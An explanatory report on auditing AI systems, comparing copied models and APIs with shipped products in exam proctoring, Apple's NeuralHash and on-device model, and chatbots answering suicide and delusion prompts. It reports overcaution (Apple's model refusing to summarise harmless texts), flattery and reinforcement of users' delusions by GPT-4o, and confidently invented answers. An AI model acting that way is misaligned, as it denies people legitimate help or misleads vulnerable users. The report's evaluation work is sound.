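|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II | 21% | 0.66% | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | – |
| LFWA+ | 0.69% | 22% | 23% | 22% | 18% | – | 21% |
| VGGFace2 | 0.42% | 14% | 20% | 13% | 14% | – | 11% |

On the fourth collection, Multi-PIE, the FNMR was 9.2% and the FMR was 19%. Burgess and colleagues average the four FNMRs to 11.47% and conclude that Examplify would disadvantage many students at the initial check. But the four FNMRs range from under 1% to 22%, so the number of students the check would wrongly reject depends almost entirely on which collection is most like an exam.

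The direction of the racial gap also changes across datasets. On VGGFace2, face-api.js rejected Black people 7 percentage points more often than White people. On MORPH-II, it rejected White people about half a point more often. The paper describes the disadvantage for Black people as significant in both VGGFace2 and LFWA+, but for this model the difference on LFWA+ is one point, and the table has no margins of error. The VGGFace2 result is good evidence that the model *can* treat Black students worse, and the researchers say roughly the same when they write that the result depends on capture conditions. It isn't evidence that the model treated Black students worse in law exams.

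The four picture collections were chosen to resemble exams as closely as possible. In three of them, for example, two pictures of the same person may have been taken years apart, just as a student's driving licence may carry an old photograph. But none consists of pictures of law students at their laptops, and two consist of uncontrolled pictures rather than posed ones.

The software around the model also affects what students experience. If Examplify used a different threshold from the one in the tests, both error rates would change. A student who fails the initial check loses only a minute if the software allows another attempt in better light, but may miss the exam if it doesn't. During the exam, a person reviews any failed check and may or may not take it seriously. The tests measured how often the model makes a mistake when comparing two pictures, not how the software handles the result.

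### NeuralHash and the version dispute

In August 2021 Apple was preparing to compare photos bound for iCloud, its online storage service, with a database of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It planned to use NeuralHash, a model that turns a picture into a short identifier, called a hash, that stays the same when the picture is resized. A pseudonymous developer found what appeared to be this model in iOS 14.3, an iPhone operating system already in use, and published a working reconstruction of its code.

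AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reports the developer's two reasons for thinking the copy was the right model. The files had the same prefix as in Apple's documentation, and the parts that outsiders could check worked as Apple had described. But the copy had trouble with cropped and rotated pictures, which Apple had said its algorithm would handle, so there was also reason for doubt.

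Apple answered that the copy was a generic version and not the one it would use for iCloud Photos. Its documentation also said that NeuralHash was part of the operating system's code, so that "security researchers can verify that it behaves as described". Researchers can do this only if they know which release contains the final model. At the time nobody outside Apple knew, and no one had found the matching system in the test versions of iOS 15.

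The cryptographer Matthew Green thought the copy was informative anyway. People had found collisions, which are pairs of different pictures with the same hash, and Green expected that if this function had them, the one Apple activated would too. He granted that Apple might change the function before activating it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021).

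Green's argument is reasonable because it concerns a general property of the design, which a new version with the same design is likely to share. An error rate is much less likely to carry over, since retraining can double or halve it without changing the design. An auditor with an old copy therefore has better evidence that a type of failure is possible in the current version than of how often it happens.

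Even the final model would have been only part of the system. Apple planned to act only once an account had about 30 matches. It would then check those matches with a second, private algorithm on its servers and have people review them. The copy included none of these steps. A test of the copy could have measured how often it produced a false match, but not how often Apple would have wrongly reported someone.

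### What copies make easier

Copies make large tests easier to run. Burgess and colleagues compared about 457,000 pairs of pictures from VGGFace2, each pair showing the same person. Doing this through Examplify would have meant restarting the program's identity check for each comparison, with a new face at the webcam. West and colleagues needed two weeks to show their photographs to TikTok's camera, and the Louisville study needed hundreds of students, approval from an ethics board and access to the students' exam videos.

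A copied model also stays the same, so it should give the same answers to anyone who runs it on the same pictures, prepared the same way. When an auditor repeats a test on a live product and gets a different answer, the vendor may have updated the model between tests. Burgess and colleagues published their selection of images, their code and their results, so a critic who disagrees with the selection can change it and rerun the test.

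They could also compare several models on the same pictures, which they could not have done by testing Examplify alone. None of the five models kept both error rates below 5% on any of the four collections, which suggests that switching to another of these models would not have solved the vendor's problem.

Finally, the auditor can change one condition at a time. When Burgess and colleagues used pictures of people with their heads turned, the FNMR of face-api.js stayed below 10% up to an angle of 60 degrees and reached about 80% at 90 degrees. The same approach could answer the question that the Louisville videos left open, by varying the light on a face and leaving everything else alone. (A copy also lets the auditor look inside the weights, whether the auditor extracted it or the owner handed it over, but neither of the exam audits did this.)

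### How a copy can mislead

Vendors give different models the same name, so a matching name is weak evidence that an auditor has the right version. Agyemang and colleagues compared 100 model bundles from Apple's television software with those from its phones and tablets. Eighty-four had an identical counterpart, though for 33 of these the comparison used only metadata. Ten existed only in the television software. The other six shared a name with a phone or tablet model but did not match it. Three of these had identical weights and differed only in an internal label, but another was a newer build, and one was a different model. Hu and colleagues found that the same app regularly has different models on iPhones and Android phones, so an audit of the Android file may not apply to iPhone users.

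The missing pipeline is harder to spot because the copied model seems to work without it. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of on-device AI security, that in phone apps the missing code can include the steps that resize the input and rescale its values.

Auditors then have to guess or substitute their own parts. Agyemang and colleagues could not identify the tokenizer, the component that splits a message into pieces for the model, in Apple's filter for American text messages, so they tested the filter with a stand-in. They also note that they recorded the label the model gave each message, not whether the phone put the message in the inbox. If their stand-in splits words differently from Apple's tokenizer, some of the errors they measured may not happen on any phone.

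Unrepresentative inputs can spoil any audit, even one run inside the app, as photographs on a screen did to some extent in the TikTok study. But the mistake is more tempting with a copied model file. Testing an app through its camera forces an auditor to think about what a camera captures, whereas a model file can be tested on any labelled collection at hand, and the most convenient ones are made up of pictures from the internet.

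A hypothetical example shows how much an unknown threshold can matter. Suppose exam software looks for a face every few seconds and flags a student after five failures in a row. If each check fails independently at Satheesan's rates of 57% for Black faces and 40% for White faces, the chance of five straight failures is $0.57^5$, or about 6%, for a Black student and $0.40^5$, or about 1%, for a White student. The gap is 5 percentage points, down from 17 for a single check, but the Black student is almost six times as likely to be flagged, compared with 1.4 times as likely to fail a single check. Real failures would cluster, because conditions such as dim lighting persist between checks, so both chances would be higher. An auditor who doesn't know the flagging rule can't tell which of these numbers describes the product.

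### How far off a measured gap can be

If someone knows how often the copy and the shipped model disagree, simple arithmetic limits the error in a measured gap. Suppose both models give a yes-or-no answer for each image, and they disagree on a share $d_A$ of the images in group A and a share $d_B$ in group B. Each disagreement changes a group's count by one at most, so the rate in group A can be wrong by no more than $d_A$ and the rate in group B by no more than $d_B$. The worst case for the gap is that the two errors point in opposite directions:

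$$|\text{gap}_{\text{product}} - \text{gap}_{\text{copy}}| \le d_A + d_B$$

If, hypothetically, the copy disagrees with the shipped model on 3% of the images in group A and 1% of those in group B, the measured gap in failure rates can be wrong by up to 4 percentage points. Suppose the copy fails on 10% of group A and 8% of group B, so the auditor reports a gap of 2 points to the disadvantage of A. The shipped model might fail on 13% of A and 7% of B, a gap of 6 points. It could also fail on 7% of A and 9% of B, in which case the auditor has named the wrong group as disadvantaged.

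The actual error will often be smaller. If the copy fails and the shipped model succeeds on every image where they disagree, the copy overstates the failure rate by 3 points in one group and 1 point in the other, so the gap is off by only 2 points. But agreement of 97% and 99% is still not enough to support a claim about a gap of 2 points.

A large gap in a copied model is more likely than a small one to appear in the product, but it may not. For the 17-point gap Satheesan found between Black and White faces to disappear, the disagreement rates for the two groups would have to add up to at least 17 points. That would be a lot of disagreement between two versions of one model, but Proctorio could easily have exceeded it if it was using a much better model of its own. A detector that found nearly every face would disagree with OpenCV's on about 57% of the images of Black faces and 40% of those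 of White faces.

Measuring how often the app and the copy disagree requires some access to the product, but far less than the full audit. If an auditor runs 300 randomly chosen images from a group through both and finds no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 1%. With no disagreements among $n$ images, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly $3/n$. The same result for a second group would limit the error in the gap between the groups to about 2 percentage points, for images like those in the sample. The images have to pass through the whole app because cropping can cause a difference as easily as the weights can. Satheesan's demonstration for Motherboard was a check of this kind, and both detectors performed identically on the same faces, but Motherboard did not report how many faces the demonstration used.

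## Does Apple's developer interface show what iPhone users get?

Apple lets other companies' apps query the language model on its phones, tablets and computers, so an auditor can test that model without copying it or monitoring an app. The interface gives access to a general version of the model. For its own features, such as the notification summaries on an iPhone's lock screen, Apple has added weights trained for each task, and the interface does not offer the weights for summaries. Two audits published in 2026 used the interface, so they are better evidence about the general model than about Apple's summaries.

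### What an auditor can query

The model at the core of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, has about three billion weights. Apple opened it to developers in September 2025 through its Foundation Models software framework. An app sends the model text with an instruction, such as to summarise a message, and gets text back. Apple (2025) named the workout app SmartGym, the journal Stoic and the video editor VLLO among the apps that use it.

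An auditor who queries the model this way tests it as it runs on the device, after compression. Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), compares the model with rivals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Apple's model scored 67.85%, and Qwen-2.5-3B, a model of similar size, scored 66.37%. Apple measured its model's score before compression, at 16 bits per weight. The version on people's phones, compressed to 2 bits per weight to save memory, scored 64.4%. Compression would probably lower Qwen's score too, so the comparison may still be fair.

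The interface also includes Apple's input and output filters, which the company calls guardrails. In the notation of the first section, the auditor gets Apple's $f_w$ and some of $h$, but has to write the instructions, which belong to $g$ and may differ from those Apple uses for its own summaries.

### Ethnicity, gender and other stereotypes in summaries

In *On-Device Foundational Biases*, AI Forensics (2026) examined whether the model's summaries treat groups of people differently. The non-profit wrote 200 fictitious news stories, each in four versions, with a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian protagonist. The model summarised each version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. The summaries mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity in 53% of cases when the protagonist was White,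 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian.

The ten summaries of each story are not independent of one another, but even if the repeats added nothing, 200 stories per group would be plenty to establish the 36-point gap between White and Asian protagonists, and probably enough for the 11-point gap between White and Black protagonists. Differences in subject matter can't explain the gaps, because the versions came from the same stories.

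In a smaller test on 200 real BBC headlines, the summaries kept women's first names 80% of the time and men's 69%. This is weaker evidence of a gender difference because the women and men in real headlines also differ in how famous they are and why they are in the news.

For the largest test, the researchers built more than 70,000 scenarios, each with two people in different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. For example, a text might mention a nurse, a surgeon and "she" without making clear which one "she" is. A faithful summary would leave the pronoun ambiguous. The model's summary tied it to one of the two people in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. About 52% of all the summaries (77% × 67%) therefore added a stereotype that was not in the text.

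The last test had 900 scenarios on eight other characteristics, including age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. In one scenario, two clients take a medical test, one of them is gay, and the text does not specify who tested positive. The model assigned the positive result to the gay client. It invented a link of this kind 15% of the time, and 72% of the invented links matched a stereotype.

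AI Forensics repeated the analysis with Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third of the size of Apple's. It invented links in 6% of cases, compared with 15% for Apple's model, so Apple's error rate isn't an unavoidable result of using a small model. The Decoder adds that 59% of Gemma's inventions were stereotypical, compared with 72% of Apple's. If each scenario counts once, those percentages are based on about 54 and 135 inventions, so the 13-point difference could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between 6% and 15%.

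Press accounts understate the size of the study. The Decoder and AppleInsider both report more than 10,000 summaries, but the ethnicity test alone produced 8,000, and AI Forensics lists 70,000 gender scenarios on its page. If each of those scenarios produced one summary, the total would be close to 80,000.

AppleInsider reports that AI Forensics acknowledged the artificial texts were "not naturalistic notifications". AppleInsider considers the ambiguous pronouns the biggest flaw, because real messages may seldom contain them. The 77% figure is the share of ambiguous messages that go wrong, not of all messages, and nobody has measured how common ambiguous messages are on people's phones.

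### Invented answers and refused summaries

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, used the same interface to study reliability. They asked the model 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about something that does not exist, and 150 similar questions that had answers. They also gave it 310 harmless texts from emails, news and technical discussions to summarise, and a large set of factual questions from public benchmarks. They gave the same items to three openly available models of similar size.

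| Result | Apple | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise: confident invented answer | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Factual question: confident wrong answer | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| Harmless text: refused to summarise | 18.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Summary faithful to the text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

"Confident" means the model, when asked, rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. Apple's model rated its confidence at 98.8 on average, whether it was right or wrong. The other models' ratings were about as useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

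Some of the large gap on false premises may come from how the researchers ran the models. Apple's model had to answer in a fixed format, which may leave less room to object to a question, while the others ran on a hosted service in their standard configuration. A program sorted the answers by looking for known phrases of refusal or correction, so it could miss an objection in unusual words. If another model invented an answer but rated its confidence at 70, that answer did not count. Pandey and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, the amount of randomness in the other models' answers, and found that it changed the rates by at most 3.5 points. They still advise treating the comparisons between models as context, and they base their main claims on Apple's model alone.

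The refusals may have come from Apple's guardrails rather than the model. The guardrails could have blocked the text or the summary, and the hosted models may have had no such filter. Pandey and colleagues switched on Apple's more permissive setting, but the outcome changed for only one of 304 texts. Which component refused makes no difference to someone using an app, but it matters to a developer deciding whether to change the model or the filter, and black-box access isn't enough to identify it.

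The refusals also complicate the one result on which Apple's model did best. If the 86% covers only the 253 texts that the model summarised, it produced faithful summaries for about 70% of all 310, a smaller share than Gemma or Llama. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the summaries were faithful. A second model gave the same verdict 88% of the time, but no person checked the verdicts.

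Pandey and colleagues also tested whether users could spot the confident errors from features such as an answer's length, hedging or readability. A classifier using 15 such features reached an AUC of 55, barely better than guessing. They write that the errors of Apple's model are harder to detect than those of any other model they tested, but the AUC for Gemma was 54, so Apple's errors are at most as hard to detect as Gemma's.

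Developers can reduce the errors without access to the weights. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question and withheld the answer if the five disagreed, the share of 76 false-premise questions that got a confidently invented answer fell from 75% to 3%. However, the method also answered only 28% of factual questions.

### What Apple adds for its own summaries

Pandey and colleagues are explicit that they tested the base model and not the "private, task-specialized adapter" that Apple uses for a task such as summarisation. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while leaving the original weights alone. Apple uses a common type, LoRA, which replaces a matrix of weights $W$ in the model with

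$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ had 2,048 rows and columns, it would hold about 4.2 million weights. With a width of 16, which Apple found to be the best compromise, $B$ and $A$ would together hold about 66,000, or 1.6% as many. A phone can therefore store one base model and swap adapters as the user moves between tasks.

Apple's 2024 technical report, also titled *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, explains why summaries needed an adapter. The base model summarised well in general, but Apple's engineers had difficulty making it follow their specification for summaries of emails, messages and notifications. It also tended to answer questions in a message instead of summarising them. The engineers had a larger model write example summaries, filtered out bad ones and trained the adapter on the rest. One filter checked entailment,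 meaning whether a summary follows from the original text.

In Apple's evaluation, human graders rated 74.9% of the notification summaries good and 10.0% poor. Apple compared its model with other companies' models, not with its own model without the adapter, so these scores don't show how much difference the adapter makes. They also don't compare summaries about different groups of people.

Apple's 2025 report confirms that Apple Intelligence features ran through adapters on top of the base model. Developers don't get the adapter for summaries. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel*, a page of its developer documentation, describes the default as the "base version" of the model, and Crosley, in *Foundation Models Use Cases*, notes that the documentation names only two use cases, one general and one for tagging content. Developers can train their own adapters, but an auditor who did so would be testing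 a new adapter rather than Apple's.

AI Forensics tested Apple's "on-device foundational model", and its headline finding concerns that model. According to The Decoder, the researchers went further and argued that the same distortions affect the personal and professional messages that Apple summarises. AppleInsider says the researchers disclosed their use of a custom app, but its account of the study's limitations does not mention adapters. Neither outlet nor AI Forensics' project page includes a reply from Apple.

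The adapter could make some of the errors rarer without affecting others. An entailment filter should remove training examples that assign a test result to the wrong client, because the text doesn't support the claim. It would probably keep a summary that retains "Hispanic" or one that drops "White", since both are true to the original. The ethnicity gap therefore seems more likely than the invented links to persist in Apple's own summaries. This is a guess based on the training method, and Apple's length limits could change the result either way.

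Pandey and colleagues call the difference between the two configurations an accountability gap, arguing that the vendor's published number describes a system that the public "cannot use or verify". That claim is too strong, because Apple also published benchmark scores for the base model, and anyone with a suitable iPhone uses Apple's adapters. However, outsiders lack a convenient way to run thousands of tests on the adapters.

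### Three versions of the model in a year

Apple lists three versions of the developer model, one for iOS 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. AI Forensics published on 12 February 2026, so it almost certainly tested the first version. Pandey and colleagues published in August but did not record which operating system they used, so their results could come from an older version of the model.

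The test date matters most for the refusals. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, the company released a new model with iOS 26.4 in February 2026 and improved the guardrails to block harmless content less often. If Pandey and colleagues ran their tests before that update, their 18% refusal rate may be out of date. If they ran them afterwards, the improved guardrails still blocked a lot of harmless content.

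In June 2026 Apple announced a third generation of models, which it built with Google. Human graders preferred the new three-billion-weight model on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 model on 23.3%, but the announcement has no figures for stereotypes or false premises. It mentions adapters only for image editing, so it is unclear whether notification summaries still use one.

The same announcement introduced a 20-billion-weight model for the most capable devices, so results may now depend on the phone as well as the software. *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly between iPhone 16 and iPhone 17 Pro*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes a developer's test of the same 50 cases on both phones, using the same test version of iOS 27. The iPhone 16 made many more calls to outside tools and completed only 30 cases. This is one developer's test of unfinished software, but "Apple's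 model" in an audit report may no longer refer to a single system.

### Third-party apps and Apple's notifications

Both audits are direct evidence about the versions of the base model they tested. Their findings apply to third-party apps to the extent that an app uses the model as the auditors did. A messaging app that asked the model for plain summaries would come close to AI Forensics' set-up. An app with its own adapter, or one that samples five answers and withholds the doubtful ones, could behave quite differently. Neither audit tested a third-party app that people use.

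The best evidence of errors in Apple's own summaries comes from the notifications users received. In January 2025, these included a claim that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, made before the final took place, and a false claim that Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025). Apple then turned off summaries for news apps. They returned in iOS 26 with a permanent label and a one-time choice to continue or turn them off, 9to5Mac reports. These cases prove that the finished product, including its adapter, made serious mistakes. They don't give an error rate, because nobody counted the correct summaries, or show whether the mistakes affect some groups more than others.

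Researchers can test Apple's features directly, as *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy Against Large Language Model-Based Inference* (2025) did with the rewriting options that Apple offers its users. A similar test of notifications could send AI Forensics' stories to an iPhone as ordinary messages. Even a few hundred would show whether the 36-point gap between White and Asian protagonists also appears in the notifications users see on the lock screen.

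## How much does behaviour change between a model's API and the product?

Researchers have sent the same prompts to a chatbot model's API and to the app or website that people use. The two behave alike on some questions, but on others one always answers and the other never does. The product is usually, but not always, more cautious than the API, and it is hard to tell which part of the product causes the difference.

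### What a chatbot adds to its model

Benchmark tests usually send a model one question at a time through an API, with no memory of the previous question. When someone types the same question into a chatbot, the model also receives the vendor's system instructions and may receive the results of a web search. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, note that ChatGPT also stores and uses memories of its users, and that Gemini draws on its users' search history.

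The vendor can also switch models during a conversation. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it might route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found no indication that this router is active when a researcher queries GPT-4o through the API. In the notation of the first section, a router replaces $f_w$, whereas instructions, memory and search results belong to $g$ and output filters to $h$.

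While testing how models answer questions about climate change, Proof News found that Claude's API said there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides" of whether climate change is a hoax, but the Claude chatbot firmly rejected the idea. AI companies had tried to dismiss the outlet's earlier findings on election questions because its journalists had used APIs. Anthropic and Meta had told the outlet that the election safeguards on their chatbots did not extend to their APIs.

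The companies had a point that API tests may not show how their chatbots behave. But an API is also a product, and results from testing one, such as Apple's developer interface, can hold for third-party apps that add little to the underlying model.

### Questions about suicide

The largest comparison, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested five models on 30 questions about suicide over three days in March. It sent each question to each model 100 times through an API and 100 times through the public website, for a total of 30,000 responses. Thirteen clinicians had rated how much harm a direct answer to each question might do, from very low risk to very high. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, classified each response as direct or not, and its labels matched those of human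 coders on 289 of 300 responses.

The APIs answered directly 77.4% of the time and the websites 62.2%. Both answered nearly all the low-risk questions, so the gap comes from the riskier ones. The table shows the share of direct answers in the two riskiest groups, calculated from the study's results for each question.

| Model | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, website | High risk, API | High risk, website |
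|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 5.8% | 61.4% | 40.6% |
| Claude | 48.2% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 60.6% |
| Gemini | 15.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 85.2% |
| Grok | 43.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% | 17.6% |
| Llama | 16.7% | 0.2% | 80.0% | 37.8% |

Across all five models, the APIs gave direct answers to very-high-risk questions 24.8% of the time and the websites 4.6%. Most of that gap comes from Claude and Grok. ChatGPT's website was more direct than its API on these questions, with 35 direct answers in 600 attempts compared with one from the API. Gemini's website was also more direct than its API, but on the high-risk questions, and Cantor and colleagues checked the API's default safety filter and ruled it out as the cause.

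There were only six very-high-risk questions, and three of them got almost no direct answers from any model. The 20-point gap therefore comes from the other three. Asking each question 100 times gives a precise result for that question, but little evidence of how the models would respond to different questions on the same subject.

A less direct answer isn't always safer. When a user reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, urging them to call a crisis line counted as a direct answer, but declining to help and just naming a support organisation did not. Grok's API answered this prompt directly every time, and its website never did. This makes the website look more cautious in the overall figures, although the API's reply was probably better.

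Cantor and colleagues sent the API requests without system instructions where the service allowed it, so they tested something close to the bare model. They suggest that apps with their own instructions probably fall between the API and the website. Anthropic publishes the system instructions for Claude's website and states that it applies none to the API by default. xAI publishes Grok's instructions, but Meta and OpenAI had not disclosed theirs. Even for Claude, this comparison can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of filters or other layers.

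### Long conversations with ChatGPT

Press reports also describe users whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. Kirgis and colleagues tested for this with 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They tried 14 opening messages, on subjects such as conspiracy theories and apparent mania, with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and ChatGPT. The language model Kimi K2 played a trusting user. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

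Two assistants marked each reply for four kinds of bad behaviour, including flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and four kinds of good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. GPT-4o's average bad-behaviour score per turn was 12.7 through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT. GPT-5's was 1.95 through the API and 2.26 in ChatGPT.

Each condition had only 14 conversations, but the gap for GPT-4o is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap for GPT-5 is less than half its standard error and could easily be noise. GPT-5 scored higher for good behaviour through the API (5.05) than in ChatGPT (3.22), but chance could also explain that difference. The abstract's claim of "large differences" between the interfaces is therefore well supported only for GPT-4o.

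Even for GPT-4o, the API version started out worse than the product on delusion reinforcement and escalation, but after about turn 15 the two were much the same. A test of single questions would have shown the difference only at its largest, before it faded.

The two graders agreed only moderately on individual turns (correlation 0.41), but the main results held whichever grader the researchers used, including GPT-5.

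The test date affected GPT-5's behaviour more than the interface did. The researchers compared API results from mid-August and early October 2025, using the same 14 opening messages and the same API model. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good, and in October the ratio was about the reverse. OpenAI describes this API model as pointing to the version of GPT-5 "currently used in ChatGPT", so it is supposed to change when ChatGPT does. An auditor who tested the API in August and the app in October could easily have mistaken an update for an effect of the interface.

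### Sensitive statements and the choice of judge

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 statements on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025. They collected one response per statement from each model's API and website, and asked three judges which response was more moderated, meaning more filtered or hedged. Two of the researchers acted together as one judge, and the other two judges were language models. The table shows how many of the 100 statements each judge found more moderated on the API or on the website. On the rest, the judge saw no difference or, in a few cases, reached no verdict.

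| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

GPT-4o's numbers in the abstract are counts of which response was more moderated, but the abstract presents them as moderation rates of 18% for website responses and 9% or 13% for API responses. The actual rates, based on the researchers' own verdicts, were 57% for Gemini's website and 55% for its API, and 60% and 58% for ChatGPT.

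All three judges lean the same way, but two of the splits could plausibly be chance. If the interface made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 almost half the time. Only Claude's verdicts are too lopsided to be explained by chance. But on the ChatGPT responses, Claude agreed with the researchers for just 14% of the statements. It may have been responding to something else, such as length, since ChatGPT's website gave answers about twice as long as its API did.

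Results from a fourth method contradict the claim that websites are consistently stricter. A small model trained to recognise moderated text flagged 86% of ChatGPT's website responses and 26% of its API responses, but for Gemini it flagged 78% from the website and 89% from the API. The averages across both chatbots, 82% for websites and 58% for APIs, don't show that Gemini's API responses were flagged more often than its website responses.

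The study also had no harmless statements for comparison, so its results can't show whether the websites are stricter about sensitive subjects or just phrase everything differently.

### News sources and personal recommendations

When a model searches the web, what it finds can differ between interfaces, as can what it will say. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, a study from the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, compared the news sources that ChatGPT cites on its website and through its API. The study's abstract reports that the website favoured popular mainstream outlets and those with licensing agreements, while the API leaned towards encyclopedias and lesser-known sites.

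According to The Decoder, the researchers analysed more than 24,000 answers to news questions in German-speaking countries over five weeks. Two news sites owned by Axel Springer, a publisher with a licensing deal with OpenAI, made up about 13% of the website's references and 2% of the API's. One of them, welt.de, was the website's most cited source but ranked 61st in the API. Public broadcasters supplied 34.6% of the website's sources and 12.2% of the API's.

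OpenAI's website may favour its business partner, Axel Springer, or it may simply favour popular outlets, some of which have licensing deals. The second explanation is plausible because the website also gave far more space to public broadcasters and matched German readers' habits better overall. Comparing licensed outlets with equally popular unlicensed ones would help separate the two. Either way, an auditor who used only the API would have seen little of Axel Springer.

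Memory and personal settings are harder to study because they differ from one user to the next. Wang and colleagues recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and returned the answers. They also sent the same prompts repeatedly to the APIs of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models they had asked participants to use. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers and 35% of the answers from users' accounts, and Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%.

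An audit of which companies a chatbot promotes would badly overstate Tesla's advantage if it used the API. The study attributes the greater variety to personalisation, but the accounts also included the vendors' system instructions and other additions, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects from those of memory.

There is less evidence on benchmark scores. Only four of the 13 prompts came from benchmarks, and the researchers chose them because the API's answers already varied. Users gave a wider spread of answers to the two medical questions, but four questions chosen this way can't show how much a model's overall score would change.

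To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the models invented user profiles or samples of other people's chat histories and ran 514 questions from MMLU, the knowledge test that Apple also used. Scores varied between ten simulated users by about 3.7 points, the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. For Gemini, the simulated users' scores were consistently lower than any score from the plain API. This part used no real accounts, so it shows that added context can lower a score but not by how much for actual users.

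### Why the results point in different directions

The studies disagree most clearly about Gemini. GPT-4o and Claude both judged its website stricter than its API in October 2025, while Cantor and colleagues found the website slightly more willing to answer in March 2026. The first study used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the second used Gemini 3 Flash. They also asked about different subjects and measured different things. A response can answer a question directly and still carry a warning that a judge counts as moderation. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

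Random variation is another problem when researchers collect only one response from each interface. A chatbot can give two different answers to the same question through the same API, and a judge may well find one more cautious than the other. Lipphardt and colleagues did not compare each API with itself, so it is unclear how many of the differences they found came from random variation. Cantor and colleagues largely avoid this problem by repeating each question 100 times.

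Vendors could make such comparisons much easier. Cantor and colleagues suggest a stable endpoint for evaluating consumer chatbots, where software could query the product with its usual layers in place. Kirgis and colleagues ask for something similar. Neither proposal would reproduce the memories a chatbot stores about individual users. Wang and colleagues want vendors to fill that gap by giving researchers anonymised or synthetic user profiles.

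### Hosted models that differ from their published weights

A model's published weights aren't enough to predict how a service will behave. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models, but Llama's API always gave a direct answer to one of the very-high-risk questions about suicide, while Meta's own website answered that question directly once in 100 attempts.

Even a plain API may not run the published weights faithfully. Large models need expensive hardware, so many developers pay a hosting company to run them. The host can save money through quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, or watermark the output with a statistical pattern that identifies it as machine-made. It can also fine-tune the model or set it up incorrectly, and customers may not hear about any of these changes.

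Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check from the outside. The auditor collects completions of the same prompts from the published weights and from the hosted service, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The main ingredient is a similarity score, $k$, which counts the positions at which two completions have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If $y_P$ and $y'_P$ are two completions from the published weights, and $y_Q$ and $y'_Q$ are two from the service, the distance for a given prompt is

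$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

Suppose two completions from the published weights share 12 tokens on average, and so do two from the service. If the service runs the same model, a completion from the weights and one from the service should also share about 12, which gives a distance of about 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they share only 9 on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether a distance of 6 could arise by chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the completions between the two sources and count how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones.

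In simulations with about ten completions for each of 25 prompts, the test's median detection rate for quantization and watermarking was 77.4%, though it was poor at detecting the mildest form of quantization. It caught every swap to a different model except those within the Llama family, some of which it detected only about three-quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine providers in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each. Eleven differed from Meta's weights. If all 31 had matched, the test would have flagged only one or two by chance at the 5% threshold used in the simulations. Some differed more from Meta's weights than a different model would have.

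A difference in wording doesn't necessarily mean the answers are worse or less fair, and the test doesn't identify what caused the difference. But an auditor has to check that the service runs the published weights, as with a copied model file.

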